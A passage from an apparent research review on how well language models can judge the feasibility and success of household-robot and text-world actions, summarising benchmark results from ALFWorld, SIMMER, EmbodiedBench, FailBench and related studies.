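Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, varied those prompts for agents that act, using several older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B. Performance fell sharply when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. The thoughts mattered much less, since replacing them with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step, gave comparable results.

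The content of these older agents' reasoning had little effect on whether they succeeded, so a high mark for relevant reasoning would have been weak evidence that a step was good. That is a reason to be careful with judges that grade an agent's reasoning, as the one in RLAnything does, although the finding is mostly of historical interest now that trained agents finish nearly every ALFWorld task.

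### How agents cope with limits they aren't told about

GroundAct, the text environment with the 50 kg cable spool, has newer results for agents. According to its abstract, agents succeed on 85–96% of tasks when the instruction fully specifies the action, and on 29–53% when feasibility depends on something the instruction leaves out. That sounds as if hidden constraints defeat even the best models. The results by category, which Wang, Li and colleagues also report, are less dramatic. Here are five of the 15 models:

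| Success rate | Direct command | Told to cooperate | Object too heavy for one agent, no hint | Tool needed, no hint | Compound collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.3% | 92.5% | 91.0% | 89.9% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 84.6% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 93.5% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 84.6% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.7% | 56.0% | 65.4% | 56.4% | 28.6% |

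The 29–53% range matches the last column. Compound collaboration tasks combine several difficulties, so an agent may have to find a tool, work out who can do what, and coordinate two agents. One example is "cooperatively repair the malfunctioning television", which does mention cooperation. A low score on such a task has many possible causes besides a missed constraint.

The tasks in the middle column come closer to testing feasibility. The three best models succeed on 91.0–92.5% of them, at most 1.5 points below their scores when the instruction tells them to cooperate. GPT-4o's score drops by 12.5 points. So the strongest agents can deal with a hidden weight limit, at least when the weight is a number in a text world.

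They may not notice the limit in advance, since they can try to lift the object, read the error message and then ask for a partner. A judge has to score the attempt without that message, so the 92.5% probably overstates how well the same model would judge the action beforehand.

Agents were worse at comparing objects, for example to find the heaviest cup. Among the stronger models, success ranged from 41.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 77.8% for GPT-4o. The agent could easily pick up a lighter cup, but it would be the wrong one, so the mistake is again one of appropriateness.

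Two further experiments are relevant to building a judge, although both tested agents. In the first, Wang, Li and colleagues gave agents a complete description of the environment instead of letting them explore. This raised Qwen2.5-72B's success on tool tasks from 56.4% to 84.0%, since it no longer had to search for the tool. But its success on tasks with a heavy object fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. The researchers attribute this drop to extra details obscuring the one that matters. A judge given a longer description might have the same problem.

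In the second, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,346 steps from a larger model's best runs. Its success rate rose from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on heavy objects. Banerjee's judge, by contrast, learned ScienceWorld's refusals very well from training data that included thousands of refused actions. The models and tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that a model can't learn what is impossible from examples in which everything works.

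### Failures that a plan's text hides

Some mistakes don't show up in any single step. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Each step is sensible and feasible, but the meal could make someone ill.

To catch such mistakes, Lu and colleagues built a text-based kitchen from real recipes. It has 77 actions, 262 objects and about 46,800 possible interactions, compared with about 594 in ALFWorld by their count. The program tracks contamination as well as where things are. The researchers asked six language models to write complete plans for 100 recipes, so this tests how well the models act. A failure is immediate if a step can't run, and latent if every step runs but the result is spoiled or unsafe.

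| Plans with at least one failure | Immediate | Latent | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 56% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 29% | 89% |

The three open models did worse overall, and at least 99% of their plans contained a failure. The standard is strict, because a plan also fails if it leaves the refrigerator open at the end.

Most immediate failures come from losing track of the agent's body. In SIMMER's kitchen, the agent can hold only one object at a time, and a typical mistake is to grab an egg while still holding a bowl. Grabbing the egg is a plausible step, so SIMMER is another text world where plausible actions can fail.

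But only a small share of steps fail. GPT-5.4's plans had 1.75 immediate failures on average, and a recipe takes about 27 actions, so roughly 93% of the steps could run. A judge that approved every step would score about 93% on feasibility and miss every failure, even though three out of four plans contain a step that can't be done.

Latent failures are a different problem for a judge because the world's updates don't reveal them. Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 as a ReAct agent that received an update from the kitchen after each step. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The updates didn't show the latent failures, and the researchers suggest that the extra steps the agent took to recover from errors gave it more chances to contaminate something. A judge reading the same updates would see a long run of successful steps.

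One method comes close to testing strong 2026 models as judges. Each model wrote a plan, reviewed it against a checklist that included preconditions, food safety and missing steps, and then corrected it. For GPT-5.4, the share of plans with a latent failure dropped from 56% to 14%, but the share with an immediate failure fell only from 74% to 63%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share with a latent failure fell from 29% to 16%, and the share with an immediate failure fell from 85% to 47%. With the checklist, both models could find many of their own mistakes, although more than half of the corrected plans still contained a failure. Weaker models gained little, and 99 of Llama 3.3 70B's 100 plans still contained a failure.

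These results mix judging with repairing, since a model might spot a problem and then fix it badly. They also depend on the checklist, which is much more specific than asking whether a step is a good idea.

Having the model predict the consequences of each action before adding it to the plan was more effective, raising the share of GPT-5.4's plans with no failures from 13% to 54%. Lu and colleagues then tested the two parts of the instruction separately. Asking GPT-5.4 only to keep track of the state cut immediate failures (actions the agent couldn't do) from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but barely changed latent failures (unwise actions), which stayed at 1.13. Asking it only to check for hazards cut latent failures to 0.55 but only reduced immediate failures to 1.57.

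## What is lost when a text task is run in a 3D simulator?

An agent that finishes a chore in a text world often fails at the same chore in a 3D simulator. It can run into physical limits that the text leaves out, misread the scene, or get stuck on the way. The physical limits matter most for a judge of feasibility.

Shridhar and colleagues tried to measure these losses separately when they introduced ALFWorld in 2020. They tested a small trained agent, not a judge, and it was weak even in text by today's standards. The experiment is still useful because the same agent attempted matching tasks in text and in the 3D simulator.

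### The same chores in text and in 3D

The agent, BUTLER, learned to play the text games by imitating a rule-based expert. Shridhar and colleagues then tested it under three conditions, with no training in 3D:

- **Text.** The agent plays the text game.
- **3D with an oracle.** An oracle is an experimental stand-in that supplies perfect perception or control. Here it tells the agent exactly which objects are in view and teleports it to its destination.
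- **Full 3D.** The agent relies on the object detector and the path-following controller, and both can make mistakes.

These are the results in rooms that the agent had not seen during training:

| Task type | Text | 3D with oracle | Full 3D | Text minus oracle | Oracle minus full 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and Place | 50% | 31% | 24% | 19 | 7 |
| Examine in Light | 39% | 12% | 0% | 27 | 12 |
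| Clean and Place | 74% | 41% | 22% | 33 | 19 |
| Heat and Place | 83% | 60% | 16% | 23 | 44 |
| Cool and Place | 91% | 27% | 19% | 64 | 8 |
| Pick Two and Place | 65% | 29% | 8% | 36 | 21 |
| **One agent trained on all six** | **35%** | **26%** | **10%** | **9** | **16** |

The bottom row gives the results of a single agent that learned all six types, not an average of the other rows. Each of those rows is for an agent that learned only one type.

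If T, O and F are the success rates in text, with the oracle and in full 3D, the whole drop splits into two parts:

T − F = (T − O) + (O − F)

T − O is the loss from the text abstraction, since the agent still perceives and moves perfectly. O − F is the loss from perception and control. The all-tasks agent lost 25 points, 9 from the abstraction and 16 from perception and control.

The share of lost points that the abstraction accounts for differs widely by task, so no single number describes the gap between text and 3D. Heating and cooling require almost the same plan: find the object, take it to an appliance, then put it away. Yet the abstraction accounts for 23 of the 67 points lost on Heat and Place (34%) and 64 of the 72 points lost on Cool and Place (89%).

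Comparing the drops in percentage points exaggerates the contrast a little, because an agent that succeeds 27% of the time with an oracle can lose at most 27 more points. But the pattern is the same in proportional terms. On Cool and Place, the agent kept 30% of its text success when it moved to 3D with the oracle, and 70% of that remaining success when it lost the oracle. On Heat and Place, it kept 72% in the first step and 27% in the second.

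Many failed attempts still met some of the task's conditions, which Shridhar and colleagues counted separately. For example, "Put a hot potato on the countertop" has three conditions: something is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and the potato on the countertop is hot. On Examine in Light, the agent with the oracle finished 12% of tasks but met 37% of the conditions.

The oracle results are the most relevant to judges. The agent had correct descriptions and issued the kind of command that works in text, but still failed far more often than it did in text. A judge scoring those commands before seeing the results would have found nothing wrong with the wording.

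### Why the split is only approximate

Shridhar and colleagues say the drop from text to oracle comes from misdetections by the object detector, collisions during navigation, and physical constraints such as object size. This is puzzling because the oracle supplies correct detections and teleports the agent, so neither misdetections nor collisions should occur. Either the explanation describes the full 3D agent, or the oracle was imperfect, in which case T − O includes some failures of perception and control.

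The text scores are probably also too high. For each row, Shridhar and colleagues trained eight agents with different random starting points and kept the one with the best text score in the same unfamiliar rooms. The best of eight was probably lucky, and luck in the text games doesn't carry over to 3D.

Another table in the same paper gives some idea of how much this could matter, because its agents were chosen by their success in training instead. Their text score in unfamiliar rooms was 39% rather than 74% for Clean and Place, and 24% rather than 65% for Pick Two and Place. That 24% is lower than the 29% in the oracle column, so luck could explain the entire abstraction loss on that task. However, the comparison is rough, and the other rule raised the Cool and Place score from 91% to 100% and barely changed the all-tasks agent's score.

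The samples are also small. Each type has 17 to 31 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, so a single task changes the score by three to six points. In familiar rooms, where Cool and Place has 25 tasks, the agent scored 76% in text, 41% with the oracle and 5% in full 3D. The abstraction loss there is 35 points and the perception and control loss is 36, far from the 64 and 8 in unfamiliar rooms.

*RoboAgent* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction, with planning easier in ALFWorld's text version than in its visual version. It names recognizing objects and their properties as a key limit. The text version removes this problem because the agent only has to check whether an object's name appears in the latest description.

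### Text training still beat 3D training

These losses might suggest that an agent should train in 3D from the start. Shridhar and colleagues tried this and got a worse result in unfamiliar rooms. They gave three agents 50,000 training episodes each and tested all of them in 3D with the oracle:

| Training | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms | Training episodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
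| Text only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| Mostly text, some 3D | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

The text-trained agent finished about 15 more of the 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms than the 3D-trained agent, and trained about seven times faster. The 3D-trained agent did better in familiar rooms, which suggests that it memorized them. Shridhar and colleagues think text helps because the agent can concentrate on learning the task. In 3D, physical problems interrupt the agent's attempts and make the expert it imitates fail.

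The text abstraction is good for learning which steps a chore needs, which is mainly a matter of appropriateness. The oracle handled perception and movement during the test, so the result doesn't show that an agent learns from text which steps are feasible.

The table also shows roughly how much these scores vary. In the earlier experiment, a text-trained agent with the oracle scored 26% in unfamiliar rooms and 37% in familiar ones. Here, much the same set-up scored 34.3% in unfamiliar rooms and 27.1% in familiar ones, based on the agent's best performance during training. How the researchers picked the agent can therefore change scores by around ten points, and the all-tasks agent's abstraction loss was only nine points.

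Converting the camera's view to text also worked better than giving the agent image features directly. The standard agent, which read sentences built from the detector's output, succeeded on 10.1% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms in full 3D. Two versions that received image features succeeded on 6.0% and 4.5%.

Early agents that learned to choose from a list of valid actions had zero success when they moved to 3D. Shridhar and colleagues report this in one sentence, without a table, and the agents were very small by current standards. But the result is what one would expect if the agents had relied on the list to rule out infeasible actions.

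The wording of the goal mattered too. ALFWorld generates its goals from templates, such as "put a hot potato in fridge". When people wrote the goals in their own words, using verbs the agent had never seen, like "chill" and "rinse", its success rate in unfamiliar rooms in full 3D fell from 10% to 3%. A modern language model would have much less trouble with vocabulary, so this part of the loss probably no longer applies.

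### An early study that scored feasibility and correctness separately

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) asked GPT-3 and other models to write plans for 88 everyday activities, such as making breakfast. It tested the plans in VirtualHome, a household simulator that accepts steps made of a verb and an object. The models wrote plans rather than judging them, so this study again tests acting.

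Each plan received two scores. Executability measured whether the simulator could parse every step and whether every step's preconditions held. Correctness measured whether human raters who read the steps thought the plan would complete the activity. Huang and colleagues point out that a plan to wander around the house is highly executable but mostly not correct.

| Source of the plan | Executable | Correct, according to raters |
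|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, in its own words | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, with each step mapped to an allowed action | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| People, using VirtualHome's own actions | 100% | 70.1% |

Raters judged GPT-3's plans at least as good as plans written by people, but the simulator could run only 7.8% of them. Much of this gap came from mismatched wording. The model might write "open TV" where VirtualHome uses "switch on TV", or "microwave the chocolate milk" where the simulator has no such action. When Huang and colleagues replaced each step with the most similar of 47,522 allowed steps, most of the plans became executable. The 7.8% is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-3 suggested something physically impossible.

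Correctness scores fell by about 12 points after the replacement. Some steps lost their meaning when translated, and some plans ended early because VirtualHome lacked the necessary action. The standard errors are 6 to 8 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The study's human raters saw only the text of each plan, and they sometimes approved plans with obvious steps missing. GPT-2, a smaller model, answered "Go to sleep" with the single step "Go to bed". Huang and colleagues suspect that raters mark such plans correct because they fill in the missing actions without noticing. A language model that learned from human approval of written plans could pick up the same habit.

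### Choosing the most probable action

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *LoTa-Bench*, ran an agent that comes close to acting on plausibility alone. The agent has a fixed set of skills, such as "find an apple" and "open the fridge". At each step, the program picks the skill whose wording the language model considers most probable:

p(skill) = p(first token) × p(second token | first token) × …

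These probabilities also depend on the instruction, a few worked examples and the skills chosen so far. The prompt contains no image and no description of the room. The probabilities are the same kind of score that Banerjee's judge used in ScienceWorld before training, although here they are used to select actions instead of evaluating another agent's.

The best original model, GPT-3, completed 21.36% of the ALFRED chores in the 3D simulator. GPT-4 reached 40.38%, but OpenAI didn't provide the token probabilities for it, so Choi and colleagues had to use a different set-up. They sorted GPT-3's 162 failures by cause:

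| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong object, such as a pan instead of a pot | 31.5% |
| Wrong action, such as picking up a tomato instead of slicing it | 28.4% |
| No visual grounding, such as reaching for something in a closed drawer | 13.0% |
| Ambiguous or incorrect instruction | 11.7% |
| Lack of physical understanding, such as putting an object on a full table | 9.3% |
| Misunderstood instruction | 6.2% |

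About 60% of the failures came from choosing the wrong action or object, and about 22% from trying something the scene didn't allow. An old model that often picks the wrong object has fewer chances to fail for physical reasons, so the 22% could rise as planning improves. Some of the failures in that 22% have little to do with 3D, since a text world also tracks whether drawers are closed.

The simulator makes physical failures less likely than in a real home. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent knows where every object is, and "find an apple" takes it to one without any steering. So the agent never deals with most of the geometry, even though the tasks run in 3D.

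### The steps that plans leave out

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at why plans can't run. It gave 18 language models a written description of the starting state and the goal, then checked the resulting plans in VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. A plan has an affordance error if it attempts something the object doesn't allow, and a missing step if it leaves out the preparation for an action, such as opening a box before fetching something from it.

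| Action plans | Could run | Missing step | Wrong order | Affordance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, VirtualHome | 81.3% | 15.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | 53.0% | 36.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, VirtualHome | 81.3% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BEHAVIOR | 69.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview, VirtualHome | 72.5% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| o1-preview, BEHAVIOR | 91.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

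The low rate of affordance errors (misjudging what an object allows) in the last column partly reflects which errors the simulator can detect. BEHAVIOR had no ready-made layer of high-level actions, so Li and colleagues wrote a symbolic simulator for it that represents the scene as yes-or-no facts, like a text game.

The missing steps fit with what the raters in the VirtualHome study overlooked. Li and colleagues connect them with reporting bias, people's tendency to leave the obvious out of what they write. People say "put the turkey on the table" and expect it to be on a plate. Given the task "serve a meal", every model set the goal of getting the chicken onto the table, when the right goal was to get it onto a plate. The mistake sounds natural, so a judge that rates plausibility would have trouble catching it.

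o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, cut missing steps on BEHAVIOR to 6%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. So missing steps aren't a fixed limit of language models.

Li and colleagues also tested something closer to what a judge has to know by asking each model to write out an action's preconditions and effects. They compared the answers with rules written by human experts, using an F1 score, which is 100% for a perfect match and falls for both missing and extra conditions. The best scores were 48.9% in VirtualHome and 69.5% in BEHAVIOR.

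The models tended to leave out preconditions about an object's state and to add unnecessary ones about where things are. They weren't asked to judge particular actions, but a judge that made the same mistakes might approve an action on an object in the wrong state and reject one that was possible. The F1 score probably understates the models' ability. When a planning program used the rules from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found a plan for 80.5% of the VirtualHome tasks, though the F1 score was only 48.9%.

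Models can also rely on what the task suggests when the scene contradicts it. *HEAL* (2025) tested models on altered prompts from the same benchmark, including a set in which the task and the scene contradicted each other. In VirtualHome, nearly all the models invented objects more often with these prompts than with any of the other changes.

### Doing household chores without looking

In the Embodied Agent Interface, models plan from a written description of the scene. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models that receive camera images instead. It has 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. Two of these, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, use high-level actions such as "pick up the book". EB-Navigation uses short moves and turns.

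In EB-Manipulation, the model controls a robot arm by writing seven numbers for each action, such as [57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1]. The first three set the gripper's position, the next three set its orientation, and the last opens or closes it. Plausibility is of little use in judging such an action, because hardly anyone could tell whether the numbers are sensible without knowing where the objects are, whereas most people can tell whether "put the book on the desk" sounds sensible.

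Yang and colleagues ran two of the models again without images:

| Success rate | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| EB-Habitat | 59.0% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 8.3% |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

Removing the images made little difference to GPT-4o's average on the high-level chores, and GPT-4o-mini did better without them. Both models lost most of their success on navigation without images. GPT-4o lost nearly half of its success on manipulation, while GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded with or without images.

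To test visual perception, Yang and colleagues included a group of chores that describe an object by its color or shape. GPT-4o did slightly better on these without images, scoring 52% against 46% in EB-ALFRED and 74% against 68% in EB-Habitat. Each group has only 50 tasks, so the difference is three tasks each time. EB-Habitat's long tasks are a clear exception to the average, since GPT-4o's success on them fell from 64% to 36% without images.

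These models are old, and a newer one may make better use of images. But the tasks haven't changed, and an agent without images can still complete more than half of the chores.

### What a good score without images implies

An agent that can complete a chore without seeing the room must be getting enough information from the text it receives. In EmbodiedBench, the text includes the instruction, the available skills and ten worked examples. The simulator also reports whether each action was valid and may give the reason for a failure.

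Plausibility alone may not have been enough, since agents can also use feedback. An agent can try a plausible action, read that the fridge is closed, and open it. When Yang and colleagues removed the feedback on a set of basic chores, GPT-4o's success fell by about 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 8, but these agents still had images. Researchers would have to remove the images and the feedback together to test how well agents do with plausibility alone.

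If an agent without images succeeds as often as one with them, the benchmark may be a poor test of a judge, because the judge may also be able to score well without considering the particular room. A test in a 3D simulator measures an understanding of geometry only if the correct answers depend on the geometry.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in EmbodiedBench when they examined 110 of GPT-4o's failed attempts. On EB-ALFRED, 55% of the errors were in planning, 41% in reasoning and only 4% in perception. On EB-Manipulation, 33% were in perception, and 44% were planning errors caused by inaccurate gripper positions.

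In some of the EB-ALFRED errors, GPT-4o misjudged its own work. In 17% of the failed attempts, it didn't recognize a mistake in its earlier actions, and in 13% it stopped because it wrongly believed the task was complete. These percentages don't measure the model's accuracy as a judge, because they exclude successful attempts.

### Newer tests that need the images

Some 2026 benchmarks include a blind test to check that text alone isn't enough to complete the tasks. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) introduces SCOPER-bench, a set of tasks for agents in simulated homes, and describes a run in which every image is black. In that run, the model Embodied-R1.5 completed 5.5% of the tasks in BEHAVIOR and 2.7% of those in ProcTHOR, a collection of generated houses.

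A low blind score has to be compared with the score of an agent that can see. On ProcTHOR, RoboBrain2.5-8B completed only 5.8% of tasks with images, while Qwen3.8-27B completed 21.1%. Part of the low blind score may reflect how hard the tasks are for smaller models. Still, a blind score of 2.7% is too low to be mistaken for competence, whereas the blind GPT-4o in EmbodiedBench looked as capable as the version with images.

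*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with the same models. Its benchmark, Causal-Plan-Bench, appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added GPT-6 Astra. It has 1,200 questions about videos, mostly filmed from the point of view of someone doing a task. The questions cover what makes an action possible, what it changes, how steps fit together, and how to recover when something goes wrong. Half are multiple choice, with four options.

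| Score out of 100 | All questions, with images | All questions, no images | Executability, with images | Executability, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 20.1 | 39.7 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.2 | 19.4 | 40.7 | 23.3 |
| Causal Planner | 45.3 | 22.9 | 48.0 | 26.7 |

Causal Planner is an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on a million similar questions. Without images, all three models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the executability questions. The wrong options evidently sound about as plausible as the right one, so picking the most plausible option hardly helps. This isn't true of EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat.

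The scores with images are low too. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model in the test, scored 43.0 overall and 46.3 on executability, while human experts scored 87.0 overall. These scores suggest that leading models still have trouble working out physical conditions from video, but they don't measure how often Astra misjudges ordinary actions, because Lu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions.

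The blind test may overstate how much the images matter. Lu and colleagues removed written information that came from the videos along with the videos themselves, so missing text could explain some of the drop of 17 to 22 points. The images may also help simply by showing which objects are present, which is easier than working out whether an action on them is possible.

Causal-Plan-Bench uses a language-model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade written answers in the open-ended half of the benchmark against a detailed list of requirements. On 900 answers, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.835 with those of human experts, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Its grades were about 3 points too high on average, and its errors included misjudging whether a proposed repair was complete. Because it was checking written answers against requirements it had been given, these results are weak evidence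 of how well it would judge an action in a kitchen.

The executability questions are about what made an action possible in a video where it took place. One type, for example, is about why the action is physically feasible at that moment. A model could answer all of these questions correctly without having to reject an impossible action.

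## Can a language model tell afterwards whether an action worked?

In a text world, a language model nearly always can, because the game accurately reports the result. With a robot, whether it can tell depends on what the cameras show. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are fairly good at telling whether the right object ended up in the right place. But the ones researchers have tested do little better than guessing when success depends on whether two parts have made proper contact.

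### What the judge has to work out

In a text world, the judge can tell whether an action worked by reading the game's reply, unless the game tracks the result without printing it, as SIMMER does with contamination in its kitchen.

When a robot tries to hang a mug on a peg, no printed message confirms whether it succeeded. The judge has to infer from the instruction and some video frames whether the gripper closed on the mug or beside it (contact), whether the peg goes through the handle (alignment), and whether the peg is holding the mug's weight (support).

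A single image can easily mislead a language model, because a mug handle a few centimeters in front of a peg can look much like one around it. Later frames help, because if the gripper lets go and moves away and the mug stays up, something is supporting it. But the gripper often blocks the view at the moment that matters, and a part that is almost in place can look fully inserted.

### Three mistakes by GPT-6 Astra

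*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026), a report by a group that calls itself the Joint Research Team, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots in simulators and in the real world. The three cases below come from simulators, where a program decides whether the task is complete. In these cases the agent checks its own work, so they are evidence about judging success afterwards, but they don't test a separate judge.

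In the first case, Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. In an image from the robot's head camera, a mug's handle overlapped the peg, and Astra concluded that the mug was hanging without confirming that the peg passed through the handle. It missed an alignment failure, and the mug ended up on the table. When it tried to pick the mug up again, it misjudged contact, taking the closing of its fingers as a sign that it was holding the mug.

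Another task was to move four eggs from a basket into an egg holder. Astra moved all four, withdrew its hand, and reported that they were still seated. The simulator scored the episode as a failure with partial credit. The Joint Research Team doesn't say which condition the eggs failed. An egg may have been badly seated, or the simulator may have checked for something the instruction didn't mention. The team found such a check in another task, where the instruction is to put three condiments in a box but the simulator also requires the soy sauce and vinegar bottles to stand upright. The egg episode is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgment than the mug episode.

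The third task was a four-piece jigsaw puzzle. Astra reported that the pieces formed the required rectangle, but it also noted that the episode hadn't ended. The simulator ends an episode when the task succeeds, so this was a strong hint that something was still wrong, and a physical puzzle wouldn't have provided it. The problem was again alignment, as small gaps remained between the pieces. Astra could tell that the task was incomplete but not which condition was unmet, and its further adjustments pulled the pieces apart instead of closing the gaps.

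The team chose these cases from videos and logs of failed episodes and didn't report how often Astra's checks are wrong. Astra also catches many of its own mistakes, and the team thinks this is the main reason its success rate rises when it gets more steps. But that rise isn't a reliable measure of self-checking, because if a simulator stops at the first success, repeated attempts will raise the success rate even for an agent that can't detect which attempt worked.

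Some failures come from the camera's position. In tests with real robots, Astra had to put a flower in a vase. On a one-armed robot, the wrist camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the mouth of the vase, then put the flower in. This is only one comparison, and the robots differed in other ways. Still, a judge that receives a finished recording can't move the camera to get a better view.

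In the real-robot trials, a person judged success from the physical outcome rather than from Astra's own statement that it had finished.

### How well do models detect success from video?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models as judges. Each model received an instruction and a visual record of one finished attempt, and had to decide whether the attempt had succeeded. On contact-rich assembly, vision-language success detectors reached at most 60% balanced accuracy, a finding the Joint Research Team cites in its discussion of how to judge robots.

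The benchmark has 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them recorded on real robots and two in simulation. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the original collectors' labels and inspected about a quarter of the samples by hand. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, which matters because a staged failure can leave traces, such as a reversed movement, that a model learns to recognize.

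They scored the judges by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes recognized + share of failures recognized)

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the mix of successes and failures. Results for RoboFAC-7B, one of the 13 models, show why this measure is better than ordinary accuracy. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in their test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On a set of 30 failures and 30 successes, the model recognized all the failures but only 2 of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 53%.

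Here are six of the 13 judges. The middle column covers household-style tasks in which an operator deliberately made mistakes, such as missing a grasp or putting an object in the wrong position.

| Balanced accuracy | Average over collections | Staged mistakes (60 attempts) | Contact-rich assembly (124 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 90% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 75% | 95% | 58% |
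| GPT-4o | 69% | 85% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 69% | 90% | 49% |
| Guardian | 63% | 70% | 53% |
| RoboReward-8B | 62% | 82% | 50% |

In the assembly attempts, a person remotely controlled a robot arm to assemble and take apart small components on a standard test board. The judges saw each attempt from two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. The mean score across all 13 was 52%.

The 60% is correct for this table, but it isn't a firm upper limit. With 64 failures and 60 successes, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus nine points. When Navasardyan and colleagues ran the two best models again in a later experiment, Gemma scored 61% on the same full images and Gemini dropped to 57%. Gemma reached 65% when they blacked out everything except the important part of the image. They also didn't test any model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. The results show that these particular judges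 were poor at judging assembly, with the best one's accuracy somewhere between chance and about two in three.

Combining several judges didn't help much. A majority vote of the three best models scored 78% on average, compared with 76% for the best model alone. On assembly, the vote scored only 55%.

### Is the evidence too small to see?

Navasardyan and colleagues think that judges' performance depends mainly on the kind of visual evidence a task requires. Judges do well when they can see which object moved, and badly when they have to establish that two things are touching or that a part is fully inserted. This fits the table and the mug. However, they didn't label every attempt by the evidence it needed, and they describe the distinction as their reading of the errors they examined. The assembly set is also unusual in other ways, since the parts are small and the judges may not know how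 the board works.

When an image covers a whole workspace, the part that shows whether a peg is fully inserted may be only a few dozen pixels. So in one experiment, the researchers gave Gemini four frames, without telling it the outcome, and had it draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the action had worked. The judge, also Gemini, then saw only that region from the fixed cameras.

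With an enlarged crop, the judge's average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. The crop corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, almost 11 points, was on a simulated collection in which a small object decides the outcome in a wide scene, so small details explain some of the errors in such scenes. On assembly, the gain was about two points, with 12 verdicts corrected and 9 made wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

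The video may not contain the information needed to tell whether an action worked. A force sensor could register that a peg has reached the bottom of its hole even if the gripper blocks the camera's view. Four of the 14 collections include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only images and the instruction, because that is how people normally use these models.

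### Which way do the mistakes go?

Navasardyan and colleagues report that judges tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. They read some of the reasoning Gemma wrote before its verdicts and found examples of this. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty to the end, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it. In another, some grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, while two other views show them on the table. Gemma answered that the attempt had succeeded.

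As with Astra's mistake with the mug, the model settled on the expected result in each case although the scene didn't support it. But the researchers looked at a small share of the errors, mostly from this one model, and followed no fixed procedure. They state that nothing in this part of their analysis has statistical support.

Another judge, GPT-5, erred in the opposite direction, rejecting successes more often than it approved failures. *OSCAR* (2026), which introduces a model that generates robot videos, tested GPT-5 on 100 real recordings that people had already labelled. GPT-5 recognized 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes, so it agreed with people on 78 of the 100 recordings.

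The two results involve different models, prompts and recordings, so the direction of the bias probably depends on the judge and the set-up. Balanced accuracy doesn't show that direction, because two judges with the same score can make opposite mistakes.

It is also unclear whether longer reasoning would help. Gemma wrote more reasoning for its wrong answers (1,868 characters on average) than for its right ones (1,464). Navasardyan and colleagues treat this as a sign that extra effort doesn't remove the bias. But a model is likely to write more about a difficult recording and also more likely to get it wrong, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning longer about the same recording would help.

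### Training helps on the robot it covers

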